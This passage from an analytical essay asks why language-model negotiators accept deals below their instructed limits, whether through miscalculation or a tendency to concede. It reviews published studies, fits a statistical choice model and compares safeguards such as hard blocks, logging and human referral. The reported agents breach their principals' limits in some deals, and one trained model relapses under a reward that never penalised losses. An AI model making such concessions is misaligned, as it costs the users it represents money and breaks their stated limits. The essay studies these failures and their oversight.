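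Three prompts, three kinds of buyer and four scenarios make 36 combinations. With 100 decisions in each and a true rate of 3%, the model should accept about 108 bad deals. It would accept none in a given combination about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so one or two combinations without a bad deal could easily occur by chance. If 90 of the 108 came from a single scenario, something about that scenario would probably explain them. A real disposition to concede could be stronger with a friendly buyer, so the rate needn't be the same everywhere, but it should stay above the rate at which the model refuses equally clear good offers.

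None of these studies has run the full test. TERMS-Bench provides the nearest evidence of persistence. The rate at which models went past their limits varied about three times as much between models as it did for a single model across the six kinds of counterpart. However, almost none of those breaches became deals, and the comparison doesn't show whether the differences between models persist when the prompt or scenario changes.

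## Inferring the cause when no stated score was recorded

Often the negotiations are over and the data record only who agreed to what, with no scores from the models and no version in which the experimenter supplied one. These data can still provide evidence for or against a cause if some of the negotiations happened to involve a harder sum, or more pressure to agree, than others.

### Which models lost money, and on which side

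Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times, with instructions to reject any deal that would lose money. The response format included a field for private reasoning but none for the expected profit. Of the 2,160 negotiations, 2,136 ended in a contract, and one party lost money in 138 of those (6.5%). All but four of the losses involved a baseline model.

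The published percentages imply these counts:

| Model | Contracts | Buyer lost money | Seller lost money | Share with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (baseline) | 218 | 74 | 5 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (baseline) | 240 | 24 | 24 | 20.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (baseline) | 239 | 7 | 0 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-32B (mid-tier) | 239 | 4 | 0 | 1.7% |
| The other five models | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only models in the study that don't reason at length before answering, and they account for 127 of the 138 losses. This is consistent with calculation errors as the cause, since a sum is easier to get right when worked through. But the two are also the oldest models, so Liang and Xu don't treat reasoning as a separate cause. Within the Qwen3 family, the loss rate fell from 5.4% for the 14B model to 1.7% for the 32B model and zero for the flagship, Qwen3-Max. Stronger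 models tend to be better both at arithmetic and at obeying an order to refuse, so neither comparison can show which improvement prevented the losses.

The comparison between buyers and sellers looks more promising, because the same model plays both roles. Buyers lost money in 5.1% of contracts and sellers in 1.4%. Liang and Xu suggest that buyers did worse because their calculation is harder. A seller only has to multiply the quantity by the unit cost of 30 and check that the payment covers the result, whereas a buyer has to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand.

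However, GPT-4o-mini produced most of the gap. Qwen2.5-14B lost money equally often in both roles, although the seller's sum should have been much easier. The difficulty of the buyer's sum may explain GPT-4o-mini's losses, but something else must have contributed to Qwen2.5-14B's.

The sellers' losses also depended on how much the buyer expected to sell, which was about 80 units in half of the negotiations and about 40 in the other half. The published rates imply that 28 of the 29 losing sellers faced a buyer who expected to sell about 40. The seller's calculation is no harder with such a buyer, so its difficulty can't explain the difference.

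One explanation is that the seller gave way to a buyer with a good reason to plead for a low price. Another is that a mistake of a given size was more likely to push one side into a loss when demand was low, because the most the two sides could gain together was about 961 with low demand and 2,161 with high demand.

### The buyer's sum

A buyer can't sell more units than it ordered, or more than its customers want. Its sales are therefore the smaller of the two numbers, and its expected revenue is the retail price times the average of that smaller number. If demand follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected revenue from ordering *q* units at a retail price *r* is

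*R*(*q*) = *r* × [*μ*Φ(*z*) − *σφ*(*z*) + *q*(1 − Φ(*z*))], with *z* = (*q* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*.

A low-demand buyer has *μ* = 40 and *σ* = 10, and the retail price is 60. If it orders 40 units, *z* = 0, Φ(0) = 0.5 and *φ*(0) ≈ 0.399. Expected sales are 20 − 3.99 + 20 = 36.01 units, which bring in about 2,161. A buyer that ignores the uncertainty in demand will multiply 40 by 60 and get 2,400. If it pays 2,250, it will calculate a profit of 150 but lose about 89 on average.

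This mistake would leave a pattern in the contracts even if the buyer never wrote down a figure. For 40 units, it makes payments between 2,161 and 2,400 look profitable when they are not. The mistake can't explain a payment above 2,400, which would be a loss even under the mistaken calculation.

The mistake also grows with the size of the order. At 50 units the true expected revenue is about 2,350, while multiplying 50 by 60 gives 3,000. If the buyers who lost money had mostly ordered more than 40 units and paid no more than this mistaken revenue figure for their order, a revenue error would be the likely cause. If many had paid more than the mistaken figure, the cause would have to be a different error or a willingness to lose money.

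### Whether "miscalculation" is the right label

As the first section explained, Liang and Xu's labels of revenue and cost miscalculation record only which side lost. The 109 and 29 cases given these labels are exactly the losing buyers and losing sellers in the table above.

The paper's main text leaves the cause open, but its appendix attributes the losses to models that "compute incorrectly but do not check results" and gives two cases as support.

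In the first case, a low-demand buyer proposed to pay 2,400 for 40 units, at a loss of about 239. It wrote that the offer "allows for a small profit margin that meets my requirements", which counts against its having knowingly accepted a loss. But the simple multiplication doesn't explain the case either, because it gives a profit of exactly zero. The buyer may have made another mistake, or it may have written that the deal was profitable without calculating anything.

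In the second case, a seller proposed 45 units for 900, although the units cost 1,350 to make. It told the buyer that the offer "respects your budget while also ensuring I cover my costs". This message was public, so it is weaker evidence of what the seller had calculated. Still, a seller that knew it was selling below cost would have had more reason to complain about the price than to call it sufficient. The reference to the buyer's budget suggests the seller was trying to accommodate the buyer, so an error and a concession may both have contributed.

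The losing side proposed the terms in both cases. A party that proposes a loss isn't giving in to an offer, though it may be giving in to earlier demands. It would help to know how many of the 138 losing parties made the final offer and how many accepted one. If most accepted an offer after several refusals, pressure would be a better explanation than it is for these two cases. The private reasoning would also help, and 138 cases are few enough to read.

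Liang and Xu also argue against attributing the buyers' difficulties to a harder calculation. For most models, buyers captured a larger share of the total gain than the theoretical benchmark predicts, despite their losses. This is a good argument that a harder calculation does not make buyers weak bargainers in general. It is weaker evidence about the losing contracts, because a buyer can do well on average and still misjudge one contract in twenty.

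### Changes in the margin and in patience

Some of the additional experiments changed the conditions but left the calculation about as difficult. When Liang and Xu doubled the retail price from 60 to 120, GPT-4o-mini's loss rate fell from 36.2% to 11.8%. The buyer had to use the same formula at both prices, so the model had not become better at the calculation.

The larger margin is a simpler explanation for the fall in losses. At the old price, a contract for 40 units benefits both sides if the payment is between 1,200 and 2,161. A buyer that multiplies quantity by price overestimates its revenue by 239, a quarter of that range. At the new price, the range runs from 1,200 to about 4,321. The same mistake now adds 479, but that is only 15% of the range, so it should cause a loss less often. A buyer willing to give up a fixed amount for agreement would also make a loss less often, because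 it has more profit to give up first. The fall in losses is therefore compatible with both calculation errors and willingness to concede, and loss rates from contracts with different margins aren't comparable.

The patience values give a better test of time pressure. Each side learned from the prompts how much a delay would reduce its payoff. With a patience value of 0.9, a party keeps 90% of its profit with each round that passes, and with 0.4 it keeps only 40%. If models accept losses because they are in a hurry to settle, the losses should be most common when patience values are low.

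The opposite happened with GPT-4o-mini. When both sides had a patience of 0.9, it made a losing contract in 27 of 50 agreements, or 54%. In the other three settings, where one side was less patient, the published figures imply 52 losses in 168 agreements, or 31%. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance. Across all models, the most patient pairs took the longest to agree, which gave them more rounds to make a mistake.

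Removing every mention of patience and delay from the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of losing contracts from 54% to 42%, or from 27 contracts to about 21. That difference could easily be chance. Together, these results make hurry an unlikely main cause, though a model can be eager to please the other side without being in a hurry.

GPT-4o-mini also accounted for 22 of the 24 negotiations that ran out of rounds, each of which left both parties with nothing although a profitable contract existed. Its failures rose from 22 to 37 when the retail price was higher, even though there was more to gain from a deal. A model that was simply inclined to agree should have had fewer failures. Accepting bad contracts while missing good ones looks more like poor judgement than a tendency to agree.

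When selling to a copy of itself, Qwen3-Max was generous without breaching its limit, as Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro was in TERMS-Bench. It kept less than 9% of the total gain on average, the smallest share of any model, but neither side ever lost money. Against flagships from the other two companies, Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three losing contracts, but three out of 480 is too few to show that a different counterpart had made it less careful.

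### A model with precision and concession

These comparisons rely on judging which pattern fits better. A statistical model of choice makes the comparison more exact, provided that the experimenter has a record of refused offers as well as accepted ones. For a party with threshold *τ*, let the probability of accepting an offer with true score *S* be

*P*(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(*S* − *τ* + *c*))).

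The parameter *λ* is the negotiator's precision, meaning how closely its answers depend on the score. When *λ* is high, a small change in the score turns a near-certain refusal into a near-certain acceptance. The parameter *c* is concession, measured in points. A negotiator with *c* = 5 behaves as if an agreement were worth five points in itself, so it is equally likely to accept or refuse an offer five points below its threshold.

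Two different suppliers can treat the familiar 49-point offer identically. The first has *λ* = 0.2 and *c* = 0, so it is careless but has no tendency to concede. The second has *λ* = 1 and *c* = 4.8, so it is precise and willing to give up almost five points. With a threshold of 55, the expression *λ*(*S* − *τ* + *c*) equals −1.2 for both, and each accepts 23% of the time. Other offers separate them:

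| True score of the offer | Careless supplier accepts | Conceding supplier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 49 | 23% | 23% |
| 52 | 35% | 86% |
| 55 | 50% | 99% |
| 61 | 77% | nearly 100% |
| 67 | 92% | nearly 100% |

The careless supplier refuses 23% of the 61-point offers, while the conceding supplier refuses about one in 50,000. The careless supplier would accept 20 of these good offers in a row only 0.5% of the time, so a small number of them is enough to tell the two apart. The careless supplier also sometimes accepts a loss of 12 points, which the conceding supplier almost never does.

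To estimate the parameters, the experimenter can convert each acceptance rate *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and plot them against the score. If the model is right, the points lie on a straight line that has slope *λ* and crosses zero at *τ* − *c*. For the conceding supplier, the log-odds are −1.2 at a score of 49 and 1.8 at 52. The line rises by 3 as the score rises by 3, so *λ* = 1, and it crosses zero at 50.2, which is 4.8 below the threshold.

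Offers far from the threshold need an extra parameter. A supplier with *λ* = 1 and *c* = 4.8 should practically never accept a 10-point offer, but a real model might occasionally output the wrong word. A single such slip would be so improbable under the formula that the fit would have to lower *λ* sharply to accommodate it, and the supplier would look careless everywhere. The usual solution is to assume that a small share *ε* of answers are random:

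*P*(accept) = (1 − *ε*) / (1 + exp(−*λ*(*S* − *τ* + *c*))) + *ε*/2.

If *ε* is 4%, the supplier will accept about 2% of even the worst offers and refuse about 2% of the best. Including some offers worth 10 and 90 points makes it possible to estimate *ε* separately from *λ*.

### Why the offers have to be final

Like the count of wrongful refusals described earlier, the formula works only for final offers, because it counts every refusal of a good offer as a mistake. If the supplier turns down 61 points in the hope of a better offer, the refusal will show up in the fit as low precision or a negative value of *c*. A supplier that bargains hard early and gives in at the end could even appear to have no tendency to concede, because its early refusals would offset its late concessions.

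Most of the decisions in Liang and Xu's study are unsuitable for this reason. The parties could bargain for up to ten rounds and took about three on average, so most refusals left time for a better offer. Only a party answering in the tenth round had to choose between the offer and nothing. GPT-4o-mini's 22 failed negotiations should each contain such a decision. If it refused profitable contracts in most of them, it was mistakenly rejecting good deals as well as accepting bad ones. If the final offers were worse than no agreement, it was right to refuse them, and the failures are better evidence about its proposals.

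An experimenter with transcripts from another study could look for similar decisions: those made in the last round, on an offer the other side had credibly called final, or in a vote that ended the game. These will usually be a small and unusual part of the data, because negotiations that reach the last round have already gone badly.

### Errors that look like concession

A second assumption is harder to check. The formula treats errors as equally likely in both directions, but a model can also have a consistent lean. Suppose a supplier overestimates every offer by *b* points and remembers its threshold as *d* points lower than it is. The expression in the formula becomes

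*λ*((*S* + *b*) − (*τ* − *d*) + *c*) = *λ*(*S* − *τ* + (*b* + *d* + *c*)).

The answers depend only on the sum *b* + *d* + *c*, so no number of offers can separate the three terms. A supplier that misremembers its threshold as 50 and never concedes gives the same answers as one that remembers 55 and will give up five points for an agreement. The fitted value of *c* is best read as the total tendency to agree, which may or may not come from willingness to concede.

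Showing the model its score and threshold, as in the four-version experiment, should remove *b* and *d*. An experimenter who can only collect choices can instead fit the formula separately to the offers with and without a buyer from the previous section. If the total lean is 4.8 points with a buyer and 3 without, about 1.8 points depend on there being a buyer, again assuming the model makes the same errors in both versions. The remaining 3 points could be a reading error, a wrong threshold or a general habit of saying yes.

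The formula also assumes that errors become gradually less likely as they get larger, but misreading a table entry changes the score by a fixed amount. Misreading the warranty, for example, adds exactly 8 points to the 49-point offer, so the model may often accept that offer yet refuse another with the same score but different terms. The experimenter can check for this by using several offers at each score. If acceptance varies widely between offers with the same score, the cause probably lies in particular table entries, and a single value of *λ* would not show this.

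### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used a richer version of this approach. They studied three games in which a player's gain can conflict with the interests of the other player or the environment. In one, the players contribute to a common fund; in another, they must contribute enough to reduce the risk of a shared loss; and in the third, they draw on a resource that can run out. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each playing with a partner that followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt.

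Abels and colleagues' analysis had two parts, which they estimated together from the same choices. The first described a model's objectives as weights on its own payoff, the other player's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs, and the environment. The second described how well the model pursued those objectives. It included a precision parameter and a share of random choices, like *λ* and *ε* above, as well as limited planning, discounting of later rounds and a tendency to repeat the previous move. As the researchers explain, a low contribution could mean that a model puts little weight on its partner's payoff, fails to plan ahead or gives little weight to future benefits, and one of these explanations can replace another in the fit.

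For each game they created 500 scenarios with different stakes, lengths and partners, and repeated 100 of them ten times. The repetitions show how much a model's choice varies when the scenario stays the same, which helps to estimate its precision. Varying the scenarios makes different aims favour different choices. The supplier's test likewise needs repeated offers to measure randomness, and offers on both sides of the threshold to show which way the model leans.

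They could also partly check the estimates, because they had instructed the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average weight on the partner's payoff estimated from the games was 0.05 when the instructions gave it no weight and 0.93 when they gave it all the weight. The method was less successful with finer distinctions, since instructions to give money a weight of one third or one half produced nearly the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. By analogy, a choice model might reliably distinguish a supplier that ignores the buyer from one that puts the buyer first, but not a two-point concession from a three-point one.

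Estimating the models' priorities and mistakes together predicted choices that the researchers had held back better than assuming that the models followed their instructions perfectly. It also did better than fitting only the mistakes while keeping the instructed priorities fixed, or fitting only the priorities while assuming nearly perfect choice. Both parts therefore seem to matter for prediction, but this doesn't prove that each describes a separate feature of the models. Abels and colleagues say that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between the two.

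The analysis started from the assumption that precise, far-sighted decisions were more likely than careless ones, so when the data fit two explanations equally well, it favoured the one with fewer mistakes. For a supplier that accepts 49 points, the same assumption would favour concession over carelessness unless the data included enough other offers to decide between them. An analyst who started from the opposite assumption could reach the opposite conclusion from the same few acceptances.

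Simple tests may not show how much a model will value the other person's money in a game. The researchers also gave the models a set of one-off choices, such as how to divide money with a passive recipient. Without instructions about priorities, all three models valued the other person's money about as much as their own in these choices, but gave it almost no weight in the games. The difference remained in the last round, when no planning was necessary.

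A supplier's answers to isolated take-it-or-leave-it offers might be a poor guide to how it behaves after ten messages from a buyer. Final offers make the choice model easier to interpret, but they are less like a real negotiation. Researchers could reduce this problem by placing the final offer at the end of a full conversation and varying only the offer's terms.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

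The difficulty of separating *b*, *d* and *c* is an example of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who tries to work out what someone wants from what they do. They model the person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour, including any mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour.

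Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. The observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations don't help.

Suppose a supplier accepts every final offer worth at least 50 points and refuses everything else. At least four explanations fit all of its answers:

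- It values an agreement at five points and chooses perfectly.
- It cares only about its points, but believes that its threshold is 50.
- It has no aims at all and follows a fixed rule.
- It wants to do as badly as possible and always picks the option that it likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two, although they seem absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By that measure, the fixed rule is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A reasonable account of someone's aims and biases takes longer to write down. Reversing both the aims and the way the person pursues them gives an explanation of about the same length with the opposite preferences. These conclusions depend on choosing a reasonable programming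 language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition here, so Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as semi-formal.

To choose between the explanations, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's aims or mistakes that can't be inferred from behaviour. People make them about each other all the time and often agree on who is being irrational. The choice model includes one, that errors are equally likely in both directions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this kind of inference can go wrong when mistakes are systematic. If the supplier always reads the column to the left of the correct one, an observer who fits the model will take the mistake for a preference.

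Some assumptions are still more doubtful than others under the theorem. An experimenter who shows the model its correct score assumes that the figure corrects the model's arithmetic without changing its preferences. That is easier to defend than assuming that an unseen calculation is unbiased, and the experimenter can test part of it by showing a true but unhelpful figure instead. An analyst who has only old transcripts can't run this test. At best, the analyst can state the assumption, repeat the fit with a plausible reading error built in, and report how much of the estimated concession remains.

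## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

A firm whose model keeps signing 49-point deals has to stop the losses even if it can't tell whether the model miscalculates or concedes. It could give the model a calculator, have a program score every offer for it, block acceptances below the threshold, or change the model's instructions or training. These remedies stop different failures:

| Remedy | Lookup error | Addition error | Threshold error | Knowing acceptance |
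|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator that the model may call | No | If the model calls it | No | No |
| Program that shows the score of every offer | Yes | Yes | Only if it also shows the threshold | No |
| Automatic block on acceptances | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions or training to refuse low scores | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### The supplier under each remedy

With a calculator, the model still decides what to type. If it misreads the warranty, the calculator returns 57 and the model accepts.

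A scoring program looks up the entries itself and shows that the offer is worth 49 points. It needs the current terms, though, and a program that extracts them from a long conversation can include the withdrawn warranty, just as the model did. An offer form with one field per issue avoids this. The program should also show that no deal is worth 55 points, since a model that mistakenly uses 45 would still accept the offer. A model that is willing to concede will accept even when given both numbers.

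A block compares the deal's 49 points with the 55 points from no agreement and doesn't send the acceptance, regardless of why the model accepted. It has to cover the model's own proposals too, because the buyer could accept a 49-point proposal immediately. But it can't correct the opposite mistake. If the model scores a 61-point offer at 53 and walks away, the supplier loses 6 points and there is no acceptance to block. So a firm that installs a block still has a reason to show the model each offer's score.

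An instruction never to accept less than 55 points may help a model that loses track of its threshold or prioritizes agreement over it, but not one that miscalculates the value of a worse deal as 57. Training could improve the arithmetic, but the firm would first have to know that arithmetic was the problem.

### The case for checking every deal

Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit verification for weaker models, which accepted far more losing contracts than stronger ones. They want it to check both parties and treat every cause of a loss alike, which makes sense for a check that blocks losing contracts. But their study doesn't test this remedy. They left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround real procurement systems so they could see how the models behaved without them.

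The effect of blocking a losing contract depends on whether the two sides then keep bargaining. In one contract from the game, a low-demand buyer pays 2,250 for 40 units and loses about 89, while the seller earns 1,050. If the block ends the negotiation, the buyer avoids the loss, but the two sides together give up a gain of 961. If they keep bargaining, a lower payment could leave both better off than with no deal. For the weakest tier of models, failed negotiations already reduced the joint gain by 3.19% of its maximum, compared with 1.65% for contracts in which someone lost money. Turning bad deals into failed negotiations could therefore protect the party that would have lost but make the joint result worse.

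The check also has to run before the other side sees the acceptance, because the acceptance may be binding. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes software that checks each message against the negotiation's rules, and repairs it if necessary, before delivering it. In trials with two models and 30 runs per condition, the check made outcomes less variable. The trials also measured how often the agents reached agreement, but that rate can't show whether the check prevented bad deals.

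### Letting a solver write the offers

A firm can go further and take the arithmetic of making offers away from the model. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) does this for a game in which two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a camper, depending on the camper's priorities. GPT-4o decides how much weight to give the partner's score and sets a ceiling on its own score. A linear-programming solver, a standard optimisation tool, then finds the divisions with the highest weighted total. The solver's code excludes any division that gives the agent fewer than 10 points. The model rates the remaining divisions, and the highest-rated one becomes the offer.

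By a fixed rule, the agent accepts any offer worth at least as much as its own latest proposal. If the scores are right, accepted deals should also meet the 10-point floor. The supplier's version would search its 243 possible contracts and discard every one worth less than 55.

In 100 simulations against a GPT-4o partner, the agent averaged 24.31 points per agreement with the full ASTRA framework and 20.75 without it. With the framework, it also walked away more often, in 16% of negotiations instead of 4%. When those negotiations are included, the averages were 21.22 and 20.12. These figures imply that walking away was worth 5 points, so a typical deal was far above that threshold with or without the framework. The agent bargained better with the framework, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it prevents below-threshold deals. The experiment also removed the whole framework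 at once, so the solver's own contribution is unclear.

The agent's fixed rules also had a drawback. One made it leave after three turns without a concession, even if the current offer was worth much more than 5 points. Against a partner prompted to be greedy, the agent left without a deal 85% of the time and averaged only 7.9 points.

The partner had no solver, and Kwon and colleagues found reasoning errors in its offers. One proposal handed out four packages of food when there were only three. In another case, the ASTRA agent offered a division that was worth 19 points to the partner, and the partner countered by asking for one worth 17. Kwon and colleagues think the partner failed to keep track of its own preferences. But the partner described its proposal as balanced between the two sides' priorities, so it may have been trying to be fair. A solver would have prevented the 17-point request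 under either explanation.

### Training a model to hold its limit

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) studied haggling over the price of a single item. Their prompt already forbade deals at a loss and told the model to calculate its gain before each decision. Five models still sometimes accepted a loss when no price could suit both sides. When they were selling, the rate ranged from 0% of these negotiations for o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

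The published rates imply that all 23 of GPT-4.1's losing sales and all 19 of Gemini-2.5-Flash's were to one buyer, o3. The seller only had to compare two prices, whoever the buyer was, so a calculator would probably have made little difference. Pressure from a tough buyer is a more likely cause than miscalculation. Some sellers may also have accepted a low price in return for an extra. The prompt encouraged negotiators to explore bonuses and bundles, and the offer form had an optional field for extras, but the score counted only the price.

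Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, receiving a reward based on the result. The table shows how often the 8B model, as seller, accepted a loss when no good deal was possible. Each figure comes from 400 negotiations.

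| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| After imitation | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.00% | 6.50% |

Imitation nearly eliminated the losing deals, but the model also closed 10 to 14 percentage points fewer of the deals that could have benefited both sides. The results were worse for the 14B model. Even before training, it accepted a loss as a seller in at most one of 400 such negotiations, so there were almost no losses to prevent. After imitation, its rate of closing good deals against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%, though it kept a larger share of the gain when it did close.

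Bergemann and colleagues trace the 8B model's relapse to the reward. The model earned points for its share of the gain from a good deal, but zero on that part of the reward for either a losing deal or a refusal. Suppose the supplier's model can't tell whether an offer is worth 61 or 49, a gain of 6 or a loss of 6, and thinks each equally likely. Under a reward like this, accepting can raise its score but not lower it. If the reward instead subtracted the amount lost, the expected reward for accepting would be 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, and a heavier penalty would favour refusal. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for losing deals but have not tested it.

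The relapse shows that rewarding a model for closing deals can undo training meant to make it concede less. It's unclear whether the 8B model had become more willing to take a loss or just less careful about checking for one.

### A block with the limit in the wrong place

How well a block works depends on where its threshold is set. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which shippers and carriers bargained over freight prices. A matching procedure then chose which agreed deals would go ahead. The negotiators included programs based on fixed rules, search, optimisation and learning. In a separate comparison, nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters competed against three of these programs. Every negotiator had a hard price limit, and the software refused any offer or acceptance beyond it.

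The limit kept the language models inside their permitted range but didn't make them good negotiators. They did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly better. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of any shipper in the comparison, although its lead could have been chance. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software.

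The carriers' limit also allowed deals that were worse than none. Carriers could accept prices up to 7.5% below a route's reference price, but the study measured their margins from the reference price and counted a round without a match as zero. On a route with a reference price of $2,000, the software would let a carrier accept $1,900, for a margin of −$100. Llama 3.1 8B found a match in all 40 of its rounds as a carrier and averaged a margin of −$113. The models' prompts gave them the lower limit, so these deals were within their instructions. Whoever set the limit would have had to raise it to the reference price to prevent these losses.

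### Keeping a record of what the block stops

A block that works well can hide the problem from the firm. The supplier's contracts are all worth at least 55 points, so nobody notices that the model tried to sign for 49 every week. If the firm later uses the same model without a block, the failure may return.

The software should therefore log every blocked acceptance, along with the terms of the offer, the score the model gave beforehand, the true score, the reason for the refusal and the model's next move. If the model gave a score of 57, that suggests the firm should show the model its scores, while a score of 49 beside the correct threshold suggests changing the instructions or the model.

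In the freight tournament, a simple count of refused acceptances would mix formatting mistakes with attempts to take a bad deal. In one negotiation, DeepSeek-R1 7B tried to accept when no available offer met its price limit. The software refused, and the model made a permitted offer instead. The log contains only the model's own actions, not the offer it was answering, so it doesn't show how far beyond the limit the price was. Later in the same negotiation, the model tried to accept three more times, with a number in a field that should have been empty, and forfeited.

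The block can also provide some evidence about the cause. After the first refusal, it could show the supplier's model the correct score and threshold and let it answer again. If the model tries to accept a second time, a wrong total is an unlikely reason, which points to willingness to concede. If it no longer accepts, it may have corrected its arithmetic or just treated the refusal as an instruction, so willingness to concede can't be ruled out.

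### When the table leaves something out

The main objection to a hard limit is that the payoff table may not contain everything the user cares about. Suppose the buyer is likely to place another order next year, and the supplier would give up 10 points now to keep the relationship. The 49-point deal is then worth 59 to the supplier, so the limit would block a sensible concession. The extras in the study by Bergemann and colleagues raise the same problem, since a seller might reasonably accept a lower price for something the score ignores.

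The software can refer such cases to the user instead of refusing them. The user would see that the deal is worth 49 points, 6 fewer than no deal, along with the model's argument for accepting it. The user, who bears the consequences, would then decide what the relationship is worth. Liang and Xu list escalation and human sign-off among the usual safeguards in procurement, so this step would fit firms' existing processes.

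Referral has its own drawbacks. A buyer that learns about it can hint at future orders in every negotiation, and a model inclined to agree may pass the hint on as a reason to approve the deal. A weak model could also send the user so many requests that approving them becomes a habit. The firm can reduce the number by referring only small shortfalls for which the model names a specific benefit missing from the payoff table, and blocking the rest. If the user keeps approving deals because of the same benefit, the firm should add it to the table so that the program can score it like any other term.
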